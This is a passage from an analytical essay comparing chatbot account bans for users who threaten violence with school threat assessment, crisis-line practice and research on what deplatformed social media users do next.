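| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the plan, that tests whether the person can do it | 62% | 15% |
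| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intent | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that leaves no alternative to violence | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Telling the target | 83% | 73% |

The violent participants reported about five of the eight behaviors on average, and the others about two. Direct threats barely distinguished the groups, as expected if making a threat is different from posing one.

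OpenAI has chosen fixation as a trigger for closing chats. The survey measured fixation by asking whether people were strongly interested in the target and often thought or talked about them. Nearly a third of the people who never became violent said yes, more than for any other behavior except direct threats. Almond and colleagues found that the combination of pathway behavior, energy burst and novel aggression best predicted violence. Adding fixation and leakage didn't improve the prediction.

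Suppose again that 1,000 people type a threat and ten of them mean it. At the rates in this study, about seven of the ten would show fixation, but so would roughly 300 of the other 990. Planning or preparation would appear in about seven of the ten and around 180 of the others. Either sign is a good reason for someone to look more closely, but is not enough to show that a user is dangerous.

Older research provides stronger evidence for fixation as a warning sign. Meloy (2012) reports that German school shooters were much more likely to show it than students who had threatened their schools without meaning to attack, although the samples were small.

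A man who types "I'm going to kill my brother" to a chatbot hasn't told his brother, so the message resembles leakage more than a direct threat, if a chatbot counts as a third party. The FBI's definition of leakage includes journals and poems, so it would presumably cover the messages of the Florida woman who said she used Claude as a diary. But a friend can call someone about a threat, and nobody has shown that telling a chatbot predicts violence as well as telling a friend does.

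The new figures also call for caution. The participants were online workers who were paid $7.50 to describe their own past behavior. Half of them reported violence, a category that included pushing and shoving. Twenty-four said they had committed or attempted homicide, which is a surprisingly high number for an online survey, and some of the answers may be false.

### How a school team handles a threat

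Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues developed a threat assessment procedure for schools in 2001. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2019) explains its five steps. Suppose a 15-year-old named Marek has told a friend he is going to stab a classmate, Jonas.

1. The team finds out what happened. It interviews Marek, Jonas and the witnesses, writes down the exact words, and asks Marek what he meant.
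2. It tries to resolve the threat as transient, meaning that Marek has no real intent to hurt anyone. A convincing explanation or an apology can end the assessment here, and the school may still offer him help. If the team is unsure, it treats the threat as substantive, meaning that it poses a continuing risk.
3. For a substantive threat, the team protects Jonas, warns him and his parents, contacts Marek's parents and looks for a way to settle the conflict. It may also discipline Marek. A threat to hit someone usually goes no further than this step.
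4. A threat to kill, rape or seriously injure someone with a weapon is "very serious." A mental health professional interviews Marek, the police look for planning and preparation, and the team writes a safety plan. The school may suspend him for a few days while it does so.
5. The team carries out the plan, stays in contact with Marek and changes the plan if it isn't working.

If Marek made the threat in anger during a basketball game and apologizes, the team could resolve the matter that afternoon, but if they find a knife in his backpack, they go to step four.

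The short suspension allows time for the investigation and the plan, which sets the conditions for Marek's return or his move to another school. Jonas gets a warning whether or not Marek is sent home. That warning is what is most obviously missing when a company closes an account and tells nobody.

The procedure depends on judgment. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* reports that raters who sorted 148 written cases into transient and substantive threats agreed on only 70% of them. A school team can partly make up for a wrong first judgment by talking to Marek again the next week.

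### The randomized trial

Cornell, Allen and Fan published the main test of the procedure in 2012. They randomly assigned 20 of 40 schools to train their staff immediately, while the other 20 waited a year and served as the control group. During that school year the schools identified 201 students who had made threats, about half of them in each group.

Students in the trained schools were about four times as likely to receive counseling and two and a half times as likely to have a meeting between the school and their parents. They were about a third as likely to be suspended for more than ten days and about an eighth as likely (a seventh in the university's own summary) to have to change schools. Schools varied widely in how closely they followed the procedure, and those that followed it more closely got better results.

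The trial is good evidence that training changes how schools respond to a student who has made a threat. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because its main results measure the schools' responses and not whether the students hurt anybody. It was also too small to show which approach is safer. If one threat in 40 leads to an attempt, as a later study suggests, we would expect about five attempts among the 201 students, or two or three in each group.

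Several larger comparisons had similar findings on discipline. Across Virginia's secondary schools, the 398 that used the guidelines gave 25% fewer long suspensions a year than the other 265. Middle schools that had used them for longer had less student aggression. But principals chose whether to adopt the guidelines, and a calm, well-run school may be more likely to do so. A later project described by the National Institute of Justice matched 260 schools using the guidelines with 267 using a more general form of threat assessment, so neither group simply expelled students who made threats.

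Much of this research comes from the procedure's primary developer, Cornell, who discloses that role in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020). Independent teams should repeat the randomized trial, though his role is no reason to dismiss it.

### How often students carry out threats

In the first field test, teams in 35 schools assessed 188 threats and judged 70% of them transient. The schools briefly suspended half of the students, usually for one to three days, and expelled three. Principals later reported no case in which a student had carried out the threat. A second study, in Memphis, followed 209 cases that were more serious, at least 110 of which involved explicit threats to shoot, stab or kill. The researchers detected no violence there either, although only five students received long suspensions without schooling.

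In a study of 844 threats in 339 Virginia schools, students tried to carry out about 21, or 2.5%. Substantive threats were 36 times as likely as transient ones to lead to an attempt, so sorting threats this way does seem to identify real danger, even though people disagree about many individual cases.

The studies' results don't quite agree. At a rate of 2.5%, about ten of the nearly 400 students in the first two studies should have tried to carry out their threats. The later study counted attempts, whereas the principals were asked about threats that students had carried out, and the principals may not have heard about some fights.

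We also can't tell from these low rates what would have happened if the schools had done nothing. The teams warned targets, supervised students and found them counselors. They also excluded some of the most worrying students, since substantive threats were more likely to end in suspension, a change of school or legal action. So some of the safety that advocates credit to support may have come from exclusion. Meloy calls this the paradox of the field, because nobody can know which people would have attacked if the team had not intervened.

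### Who noticed before an attack

Someone noticed worrying behavior in every one of the 63 shooters the FBI studied, and the average shooter showed between four and five kinds of it. Spouses or partners noticed it in 87% of the shooters who had one, and schoolmates noticed it in 11 of the 12 who were students. Relatives noticed it in 68% of all the shooters, friends in 51% and co-workers in 40%.

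The most common response was to speak to the shooter directly, which at least one person did in 83% of the cases. In 54%, at least one person did nothing. Somebody reported the shooter to an authority other than the police in 51%, talked it over with a friend or relative in 49%, and told the police in 41%. The categories overlap because several people might notice the same shooter and react differently.

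Leakage occurred in 56% of the cases, and seven of the eight shooters under 18 had leaked. Silver and colleagues found that no bystander had reported the leakage to the police. Perhaps people feared overreacting, or didn't know what the police would do.

In 2021 the Secret Service also published a review of 67 school plots that were stopped in time. Friends, classmates and other peers were the ones who most often saw or heard the plotters communicate about their plans. Both plotters who are stopped and those who carry out attacks tend to tell people, so preventing an attack depends heavily on what the listener does next.

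This favors keeping a potentially violent person among people who know him, provided they have someone to report their concerns to. In one comparison of Virginia high schools, students at schools using the guidelines were more willing to seek help over threats. Students may be more willing to report a threat if they don't expect the school to punish a friend severely for a careless remark.

The FBI's figures can't prove it, though, because the study had no comparison group of people who behaved in the same worrying ways and hurt nobody. Having people around who noticed the behavior also didn't prevent any of these 63 attacks.

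### Suspension, expulsion and dismissal

According to the law firm Fisher Phillips's summary of a U.S. Secret Service (2018) guide for school threat assessment teams, removing a student from school doesn't eliminate the risk to the community, and many students have attacked while suspended or after they stopped attending. The Secret Service's *What is a behavioral threat assessment in school* (2025) adds that an assessment is neither a disciplinary process nor a form of zero tolerance.

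One practical reason not to exclude a dangerous student is that the police often can't take over. CNA (2025), an American research organization, points out that most school cases begin before the student has done anything that would support a criminal charge. A school that expels him can't assume anyone else will watch him. CNA describes threat assessment as cooperative at its best, even when it takes some coercion.

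A team also needs the person to talk, and a student who expects to be removed from school that day has good reason to say nothing. The 2018 guide advises teams to show that they want to help, because a student may then say more about his frustrations and plans, and his parents may share their own worries. The Star Tribune quotes Holly Ryan, a child psychologist who assesses threats for a Minnesota school district, as preferring this kind of intervention to expulsion.

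One case in the guide shows how a former student can go unmonitored. In 2012, users of an online forum became worried when a young man threatened to attack his school. Federal investigators met him in March 2016 after he made comments in a chat room about a mass shooting, and a relative told them that he liked to make outlandish statements. In December 2017, aged 21, he killed two students at his former high school and then himself. He may have left the school without being expelled, so the case isn't evidence about expulsion. It does show that a person can stay interested in a place after leaving it, and that one visit from investigators is a poor substitute for continuing contact.

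Exclusion may also deepen a grievance or bring an attack forward. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services notes that last resort behavior often follows a loss in love or at work. In the FBI's study, an adverse employment action was the main grievance of ten of the 63 shooters, and 19 of the 55 adults attacked a current or former workplace. At least 22 shooters had a triggering event related to their grievance, such as losing a job, a romantic rejection or a court ruling. The report concludes that these events seem to have sped up the attacks but not determined their course.

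That is a reason to plan a dismissal carefully, but not to keep every threatening employee. Employers dismiss many people who never hurt anyone, and the FBI didn't compare them with the shooters. The examples of students who attacked while suspended have the same weakness as the Tumbler Ridge ban, because nobody counts the suspended students who stayed home and calmed down. No study described here randomly assigned dangerous people to stay or leave and then measured violence.

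### When exclusion can protect someone

Jonas shouldn't have to sit next to Marek, who has threatened to stab him and brought a knife. Moving Marek to another class or school puts distance between them, and a few days at home give the team time to find out how serious he was. Marek's right to an education doesn't oblige Jonas to take the risk.

Exclusion works best when the danger is to a particular place or person. In the FBI's study, 73% of the shooters had a known connection to the place they attacked, so keeping them out might have helped in some cases. A factory that dismisses a man for threatening his manager can cancel his entry card, tell the guards and warn the manager. But someone still has to watch for him in the parking lot, and he could also go to the manager's home.

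The sentence in the Florida stalking case requires the man to stay away from the woman and to be monitored electronically. This protects her better than distance alone because someone will probably know if he breaks the order.

A school can do the same thing more gently. It can keep Marek out of the building while a counselor calls him every day, his parents lock up any weapons, and the team tells Jonas's family what has changed. If the calls stop when the suspension starts, the school protects only its own building and loses its best chance of noticing that Marek is getting worse.

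### What an account ban leaves out

A suspension at least keeps Marek away from Jonas. If OpenAI bans Pavel from ChatGPT, he may lose a tool, as defenders of the ban argue, but the ban doesn't keep him away from his brother-in-law.

The school also still knows who Marek is. It has his parents' phone number, teachers who have known him for years and a date when he is due back. OpenAI may have only an email address and a payment card for Pavel. Once it bans him, it usually can't see what he does, and it can't learn what he is doing now from research on what banned users do elsewhere.

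But keeping Pavel's account open isn't equivalent to keeping Marek in school, because Marek gets a counselor, a safety plan and adults who see him in person, while Pavel gets a chatbot that may or may not be helping. If nobody reads Pavel's chats before Friday, leaving the account open gives his brother-in-law no more warning than a ban would.

Chats may still contain things that other people miss. The FBI found that planning was often hard to observe because so much of it happens in a person's head, and investigators sometimes learned of it only from journals and computers after the attack. Pavel's sister might notice that he is drinking more, while ChatGPT has three weeks of messages about what he wants to do to her husband. A threat assessment team would want both her observations and the messages before anyone closed the account.

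The threat assessors' objection is therefore strongest against a ban that nobody follows up. If OpenAI gives the police Pavel's messages and then bans him, officers can talk to his family, warn his brother-in-law and visit Pavel again the following week. They would lose whatever he might have typed next, which could be important, but someone would still be checking on him.

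## How crisis lines handle callers who may harm others

A crisis line has more in common with a chatbot than a school or a police negotiator does. People contact it by choice, often anonymously, and can leave whenever they like. Many lines answer texts and chats as well as calls. Most exist to prevent suicide, but some callers say they want to kill somebody else.

The main American service is the 988 Lifeline, a national number that connects people to local crisis centers. Draper writes in *Developing Crisis Service Tools For Preventing Harm to Others* that the Lifeline has national standards for assessing suicide risk but only a 2022 tip sheet for assessing violence. Draper used to direct the service and now works for a company whose software includes a violence assessment, so he has a commercial reason to point out the gap. But his account fits the Lifeline's own *Lifeline Suicide Safety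 Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026), which defines emergency intervention without consent only as a response to suicide risk.

Threats against others also seem to be rare. Crisis Text Line's *Who We Are*, from about 2020, reports that people who texted the American service mentioned suicidal thoughts in 28% of conversations. They mentioned thoughts of killing someone else only two or three times a week, usually in a school shooting or the murder of a partner. The service held thousands of conversations a day, so such conversations were probably fewer than one in 4,000. A counselor could volunteer for years without having one, which may be why many respondents to a 2023 CrisisCrowd survey wanted to hear how experienced colleagues handle them.

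### A call from Pavel

Suppose Pavel, the carpenter in the invented case, calls a crisis line on Friday night instead of opening a chatbot. He is drunk, and within a minute he tells the counselor, Ruth, that he could break his brother-in-law's neck.

Ruth has to find out whether he means it, so she asks, "Are you thinking of killing him?" The most detailed public script for such a call, the *Threat Assessment Job Aid* (2023), has equally blunt questions. NAMI, an American mental health charity, wrote it for its information helpline. Studies of suicide have generally found that asking about it doesn't plant the idea. Nobody seems to have shown the same for asking about killing someone else, but the question is very unlikely to give the idea of violence to a man who has just mentioned breaking a neck. Asking also gives someone who is only venting an easy chance to say no.

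Pavel says he doesn't know. Ruth asks for his brother-in-law's name and current location, since nobody can warn or protect a person they can't identify. The brother-in-law is alone at the workshop, ten minutes away by car.

Ruth then asks Pavel what he is planning to do, when, and whether he has hurt anyone before. He says he has his car keys in his hand, wants to go tonight, and broke a colleague's nose two years ago. NAMI counts both past violence and recent drinking as risk factors, so the risk now looks higher. Ruth also asks what has kept him at home so far. Pavel says his sister, who is married to the man, would never speak to him again. Draper calls such reasons "buffers," and they are at least as useful as the risk factors because Ruth can build on them.

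The next task is to agree on something that makes the coming hours safer. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' Veterans Crisis Line requires a three-part plan, according to a report by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), *Insufficient Veterans Crisis Line Management of Two Callers with Homicidal Ideation* (2021). The plan should put the means of killing out of reach, help the caller cope or avoid triggers, and cover what the caller will do next. For Pavel, that could mean giving his keys to his neighbor Tomas, not drinking any more, and calling a lawyer on Monday. Ruth asks Pavel to put Tomas on the phone, because Tomas's confirmation that he has the keys is much more reliable than a promise from Pavel, who is drunk.

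Ruth has been messaging her supervisor throughout. NAMI tells its staff to raise the alarm as soon as they start assessing a possible threat. The Washington State Department of Health's *Washington 988 Lifeline Crisis Center Best Practice Guidelines* (2024) recommend that counselors decide together with a supervisor whether to send emergency services. The supervisor's opinion matters because Ruth may not be a clinician. In Washington, 988 counselors must be fully trained but don't need a formal education, although a center can have clinically trained staff assess the riskiest callers.

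Together they look for the least intrusive action that will keep people safe. 988 Lifeline (2024) expects counselors to call emergency services only if harm to the caller or others is imminent or under way and they can't agree with the caller on a less invasive plan. If Tomas has the keys and stays the night, Ruth can arrange to call back in the morning. If Pavel refuses and heads for the car, her supervisor should send the police to the workshop while Ruth keeps him on the line.

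The first outcome is the weak point, even though everything seems to have gone well. Unlike Jonas in the school example, Pavel's brother-in-law gets no warning, so his safety depends on an agreement he doesn't know about.

### A caller with a gun in the basement

The inspector general's report describes a case in which the Veterans Crisis Line got these steps wrong. In the fall of 2019, a veteran in their seventies with schizophrenia contacted the line by chat and mentioned wanting to shoot a relative for taking away their medication. The chat responder found the conversation hard to follow and sensibly transferred the veteran to a colleague on the phone.

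The veteran told the second responder that they were sitting with a gun for protection and did not intend to shoot anyone except in self-defense. The veteran lived in a basement apartment in the relative's house. The responder suggested watching television, but the veteran declined. The responder never discussed putting the gun out of reach. After ending the call, the responder told a supervisor that the veteran and the relative did not live in the same house. The supervisor advised calling back and, if necessary, arranging a welfare check.

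The responder called back, but nobody answered. The responder then took a break of about six minutes, during which they opened a YouTube video, and then phoned another family member. The veteran had just called that family member to report shooting the relative, who died.

The VA OIG consulted five experts about a similar scenario. All five would send emergency services immediately if a caller had a weapon and was in the same place as an identified target. They also wanted the responder to stay on the line while arranging this, as the American Association of Suicidology's standards advise. An earlier dispatch might have saved the relative, though the police might not have arrived in time.

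The supervisor also made mistakes, relying on a summary that left out the most important fact and not asking about the gun. A chatbot company could avoid relying on an incomplete summary by giving its reviewers the whole conversation.

In a second case in the report, the handover failed even though the first responder did the right thing. An anonymous caller spoke of suicide and of killing a family member, then hung up. The responder asked for an emergency rescue. Twelve minutes after the first call, the caller called back and completed a safety plan with a different responder, who probably didn't know about the rescue request and so had no reason to ask where the caller was. The staff responsible for contacting the local police didn't do so for about six and a half hours.

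### When a line tells someone else

Samaritans, the British and Irish listening charity, once promised absolute confidentiality, even after a caller's death. According to e-Volunteerism, that promise was tested in 2003, when a caller confessed to murdering a girl. The volunteer, Ray Osborne, told the police, who then listened in on further conversations with the charity's cooperation.

Today Samaritans makes exceptions to confidentiality, but they don't clearly cover a man like Pavel. Samaritans' *Privacy Statement* (2025) mentions children and vulnerable adults at risk, and Central London Samaritans' *Privacy Statement* lists terrorism, bomb warnings and court orders. Samaritans' *Learn about our Safeguarding Policy* commits Samaritans to raising concerns when identifiable "children or adults" may be seriously harmed. That could include the brother-in-law, but the policy is about "adults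 at risk," a British term that usually means people who can't easily protect themselves.

Other services are more explicit. Nightline Association's *Risk of Imminent Harm to Others Policy*, for student-run listening lines in the UK, treats a threat as imminent if the caller really intends to act within minutes or hours. Aware (2025), an Irish charity, says it may share information if someone reveals plans to harm another person. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Crisis Text Line may give a texter's details to emergency services if it believes this will prevent death or serious injury. The table applies these policies to two messages from Pavel. The responses in it are inferred from the policies, and a supervisor might decide differently.

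| Service | On Tuesday: "I'm going to hurt him on Friday" | On Friday: "I'm on my way there now" |
|---|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline | Assess him and agree on a safety plan; probably no police | Call emergency services unless he agrees to turn back |
| Crisis Text Line | Ask about his plan, method and timing, then work on staying safe | Share his details with emergency services if he won't calm down |
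| Samaritans | Listen and explore his feelings; the rule on telling anyone is unclear | Possibly tell the police, if it can identify him |
| Nightline Association | Report the threat to the line's parent body | Call 999, the British emergency number |
| Aware | May already share the information | May share the information |

The services differ most in what they would do on Tuesday, when there is still plenty of time to intervene. Under a rule that requires imminent danger, like OpenAI's stricter test from 2025, the line may not tell anyone outside about Pavel's plan until he is in his car.

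Reporting earlier also has drawbacks. Nightline Association tells volunteers to report possible threats to the parent body, and one of its examples is "I experience intrusive thoughts of harming others." A student with obsessive-compulsive disorder could therefore become the subject of a safeguarding report for describing a symptom. At the other extreme, the *Helpline confidentiality policy* of CALM, a British suicide prevention charity, allows staff to break confidentiality once a caller has seriously hurt someone and put that person's life in danger, which is too late to do more than get an ambulance there quickly.

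A crisis line also needs to know where to send help. Samaritans hides phone numbers and email addresses from its volunteers, so they often can't identify a caller who wants to stay anonymous. NAMI, by contrast, suggests asking high-risk callers friendly questions that will reveal where they are, such as what city they live in so that the specialist can look for therapists nearby. I find this hard to object to when a man is driving toward his victim, but it is a kind of trick, and a caller who later realizes it may never trust a helpline again.

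Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) goes further and calls for an end to all interventions without the caller's consent. The hotline, run by and for transgender people, argues that 988 has made such interventions routine. The argument for requiring consent is serious for suicidal callers but much weaker for Pavel, who can't consent to danger on his brother-in-law's behalf. Still, a reputation for sending the police may keep away both suicidal callers and those who might harm others.

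### When a line hangs up

Crisis lines end some conversations, mostly to protect staff and keep the line free for others. Some callers insult the counselor, call dozens of times to tie up the line, or describe fantasies for sexual gratification.

Staff first have to check whether an abusive caller is also dangerous. 988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020, updated 2024) tells counselors to ask directly whether there is an emergency and whether the caller is thinking of suicide or of harming or killing anyone else. Counselors then explain what help the line can offer. If the abuse continues, they say firmly that they are ending the contact and explain why.

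Under the guidance, shouting or swearing does not count as abuse in itself. A person in crisis may be furious, and the counselor should let them explain and avoid orders such as "Calm down." Counselors treat sexual calls as genuine until the caller shows otherwise, keep their replies brief, and point out what seems to be happening before they hang up. They invite even prank callers to call again if they need help, since these callers may be testing whether the line is safe.

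The Veterans Crisis Line has a stricter rule about disconnecting when someone is in danger. *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, reports that since December 2024 responders have had to try once to redirect an abusive caller before disconnecting. But if they have identified a risk of harm to the caller or anyone else, they can't disconnect until they have reduced it. This is close to Anthropic's 2025 exception for Claude, except that a responder can also get a supervisor to send the police.

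How a crisis line responds should depend partly on whom the caller is threatening. If a caller shouts that he will come and find the call-taker, she can reasonably treat this as abuse, and the center may contact the police. If he swears at her while talking about harming his brother-in-law, his rudeness is not a reason to hang up. Nobody should have to endure an hour of insults, but a colleague can take over the call.

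Some crisis lines are reluctant to ban anyone. The 988 Lifeline doesn't allow its centers to block people by phone, chat or text. If nothing else works, a center may send an abusive caller to a recorded message, but only after staff have judged that the person isn't at risk and have consulted the national service. The Veterans Crisis Line can place difficult callers in a queue for 10 or 30 minutes, where they hear a recorded message on how to get out of the queue and what to do in a crisis. Its policy requires a weekly review of whether each person should remain subject to these waits, and GAO found that staff completed 89% of these reviews within seven days.

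That is much gentler than an account pause, because the caller can still get through the same evening and someone regularly checks whether the restriction makes sense.

Other services keep more power to exclude people. Samaritans may limit a caller's access, but it tries to explain why and may arrange a call about what support the caller needs. Crisis Text Line's *Terms of Service* (2024) allows the service to cut off anyone who threatens or tries to harm others. Read literally, this could include a texter who confesses to planning a murder. In practice, its counselors assess such people and try to make them safer, so the rule is probably meant for people who misuse the service.

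### What the outcome studies measure

Research on crisis lines is almost entirely about suicide. Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and her colleagues have done much of the best-known work. In a 2007 study, they assessed 1,085 suicidal callers and followed up with 380 of them in the weeks after the call. Callers became less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease afterward.

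A later study by Gould's team covered 491 callers whom counselors considered at imminent risk of suicide. Counselors got the caller to help with their own safety in about three-quarters of these calls and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. So even very distressed people will often agree to a plan. But the counselors were reporting on their own calls, and someone who wants to die may cooperate more readily than someone who wants revenge.

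Reviews of the wider research are encouraging, but with large caveats. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) found nine studies of telephone lifelines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. But people tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 84% had a favorable outcome, meaning that the responder resolved the problem during the call or referred the caller to local care. The reviewers judged the study to be at high risk of bias.

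Crisis Text Line (2020) reports that its counselors calmed 60% of the texters they judged to be at imminent risk. The other 40% of these conversations ended with a call to emergency services, about 28 a day. The service doesn't report separately on texters who threatened somebody else, so the 60% doesn't show how often counselors calmed them. At two or three a week, these texters would barely change the overall figure even if counselors failed to calm any of them.

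No published study seems to have followed callers with homicidal thoughts to find out whether they hurt anyone, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Draper describes a young man in Colorado who called the Lifeline in 2006, after a television drama about a school shooting showed its number. He said he planned to attack his school and kill himself. The counselor talked with him until he agreed to a visit from the police, who found guns and ammunition. Draper believes the call saved several lives, and it may well have. But because the police also intervened, the case supports combining talking with a handover to police much more than it supports talking alone.

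Text-based crisis lines may also do worse than these studies of phone calls suggest. Responders at the Veterans Crisis Line sometimes handle two chats at once. In GAO's survey, 43% of chat responders said their workload could make it hard to attend fully to people's needs and keep them safe, compared with 31% of those on the main phone line. Only about half of the staff answered, so the true figures could differ. The people who review a chatbot's conversations have the same problem, though the chatbot itself does not.

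### Helplines for people who fear what they might do

A few helplines are for people worried about their own behavior. In Britain, the Respect Phoneline takes calls from people who abuse their partners and want to stop. Australia has a similar line for men, the Men's Referral Service. A caller doesn't have to present himself as a victim to get help, and the staff expect him to minimize what he has done. They can take his distress seriously without agreeing that his partner caused it.

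There seems to be no controlled trial showing that people who call such lines go on to hurt their partners less. Such a trial would be difficult to run because many callers are anonymous, and a man's report that he has stopped is poor evidence unless his partner can safely confirm it.

The Stop It Now helpline, which the Lucy Faithfull Foundation runs in the UK, advises people who are worried about their sexual thoughts or behavior toward children. Callers can stay anonymous. The helpline will pass on information that identifies a child at risk, but a man who has never touched a child can describe his thoughts without expecting the police to come. This gives him a reason to call before he has done anything. But nobody can find him if he gives no identifying details and then changes his mind about getting help.

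The best data come from an online treatment rather than a helpline. In a trial published in 2022 by Johanna Lätth and colleagues, 160 people who viewed sexual abuse images of children, many of them recruited through hidden internet forums, received either eight weeks of anonymous therapy or a placebo program. Both groups reported spending less time on the images. The therapy group cut down slightly more, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The results were self-reported, and the participants had volunteered for help, which Pavel may never do.

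## What people do after a platform bans them

Crisis lines and chatbot companies usually don't know what people do after being blocked or banned. Social media researchers can learn more, because people who lose an account or a forum often keep posting publicly elsewhere. Supporters of bans say this research shows that bans reduce harm, while critics say it shows that bans push people somewhere worse. Findings support both views, largely because the studies follow different people.

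### When Reddit closed its hate forums

Reddit consists of thousands of forums on separate topics. In the summer of 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, whose members mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 members of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 members of r/CoonTown. They matched each member with a similar Reddit user from outside the two forums and compared how often the members and their matches used hateful words typical of the closed forums.

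After the closure, r/fatpeoplehate members used 91% fewer of these words relative to the matched users, and r/CoonTown members used 81% fewer. On a broader word list that software had compiled and nobody had edited, the drops were 82% and 59%. About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit altogether, compared with 10% of their matches. Some members set up copycat forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

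Part of these drops was automatic, because the researchers counted words across the whole of Reddit and members could no longer post in the place where they had used hateful words most. In the forums they moved to, their use of those words didn't change significantly. The closures seem to have stopped the hatred from spreading within Reddit, but the drops are weak evidence that anyone became less hateful. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concede that Reddit had in a sense made these users "someone else's problem."

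In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once but left their members' accounts open. For *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) identified 112 of the larger forums and avoided the automatic effect by counting only what some 189,000 members wrote elsewhere on Reddit. The members used about 20% fewer slurs, even compared with other people in the same discussions, and the most active members commented 10% more than before. The 20% drop is far smaller than 80% or 90%, but it is better evidence that people changed how they wrote.

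A minority of users who stayed on Reddit after the same closures became much more toxic, according to *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024). The study measured toxicity among 13,963 of these users with software that rates how hostile or abusive a message is. The effect was particularly strong among people from r/The_Donald, a forum of Donald Trump's supporters.

### When a community moves to its own site

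After Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020, the forum's leaders directed them to a website of their own, and many left for it. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships, had also moved to their own website after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

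Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community, and both attracted fewer newcomers. The average member of the new sites did post more, but the people who moved had already been the keenest posters, so the higher average doesn't show that the ban made people post more. The 8,651 people who used the same name on r/The_Donald and its successor typically posted a little over half as much as before. The most active quarter of them cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level.

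Their posts also became nastier. Among the matched Trump supporters, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32%. The rise among the incels was smaller and could have been chance. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger change in a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that moved from Reddit to Voat, a less moderated copy of Reddit. About 20% of a typical user's messages were toxic before the move, and almost 40% after it.

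Where people go after a ban may matter as much as who they are. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) points out that Voat was tiny when r/fatpeoplehate members arrived in 2015, but it already had several like-minded groups when QAnon believers came in 2018.

### When a platform suspends a person

Suspending a user is closer to what OpenAI does when it bans someone than closing a forum is, because members of a closed forum can still use the rest of the site. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues looked for suspended Twitter and Reddit users on Gab, a social network with very little moderation. They matched profile names and used software to check that each pair of accounts belonged to one person, which gave them 3,074 people from Twitter and 5,216 from Reddit.

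Both groups posted more often on Gab, and the Reddit group also became more toxic overall. About 60% of the Twitter group became slightly less toxic, while about 20% became much more toxic. The Twitter group's average follower count fell from 7,764 on Twitter to 167 on Gab.

The researchers started with people on Gab and worked backward, so their sample leaves out everyone who gave up after a suspension and anyone who changed names to avoid being found. A person planning an attack has more reason than most to change names.

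*Banned* (Mitts, 2021) has a better design because it includes a comparison group. Mitts, a political scientist at Columbia University, tracked about 30,000 people who had accounts on both Twitter and Gab. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of those were posting on Gab. In the 90 days after suspension, their hate speech on Gab was about 17% higher than before.

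But this was the winter of the US election and the storming of the Capitol, and hate speech was also rising among users who weren't suspended. After 30 days, the suspended users' hate speech had risen more than that of everyone else who had both accounts, by roughly 10% of its earlier level. By 90 days the difference was about 6%, too small to distinguish from chance. The differences are larger when suspended users are compared with people who had posted similar amounts of hate beforehand, about 17% and 11%, though the 90-day figure is only weakly significant. So a suspension probably makes some people angrier for a few weeks, but it is much less clear whether it changes them permanently.

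Hostile language also depends on who is around to argue with. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that people banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr, a right-wing alternative, as people who used both services. But the people who used both were more toxic on Twitter, where they could insult their political opponents. Someone who sounds calmer after moving to another platform may just have no opponents there.

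### When Facebook removes the leaders

Some of the best evidence for bans concerns people who weren't banned. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. Both worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and could see what people viewed as well as what they posted. They followed 26,359 members of the organizations' audiences and compared those whose organization Facebook had already disrupted with those whose organization it disrupted later.

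Audience members saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day before the removals and nearly half an item less afterward. People who had rarely looked at the organizations' posts improved most. The closest followers viewed and posted more hate at first, but within two months they too had dropped below their earlier level.

A short backlash followed by improvement is encouraging, and it suggests that one week is too soon to judge a ban. But the data on the people Facebook removed end on the day of their removal, so we can't tell from the study whether they calmed down, found another audience or did something worse.

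### How both claims can be true

A ban can improve the original platform and shrink a group's total reach while making some of its members more extreme. If a community's posts fall by 55% and the share that is toxic rises by a third, the total number of toxic posts still falls by about 40%. The public then has less hatred to read, but the risk of an attack may still rise, because a single member who becomes more extreme can kill people even if many others lose interest.

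Casual members are usually the first to leave. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that a campaign to force an extremist forum offline cut its activity by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core users stayed, and newcomers became more toxic in their first weeks.

Losing a platform doesn't always reduce people's reach by much. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* studied users of Parler, a lightly moderated network, after it went offline in January 2021. They became more active on other fringe sites, and their total activity across such sites didn't fall significantly. Studies that count posts on one or two platforms can miss this, because users move to different sites and many of them read without posting.

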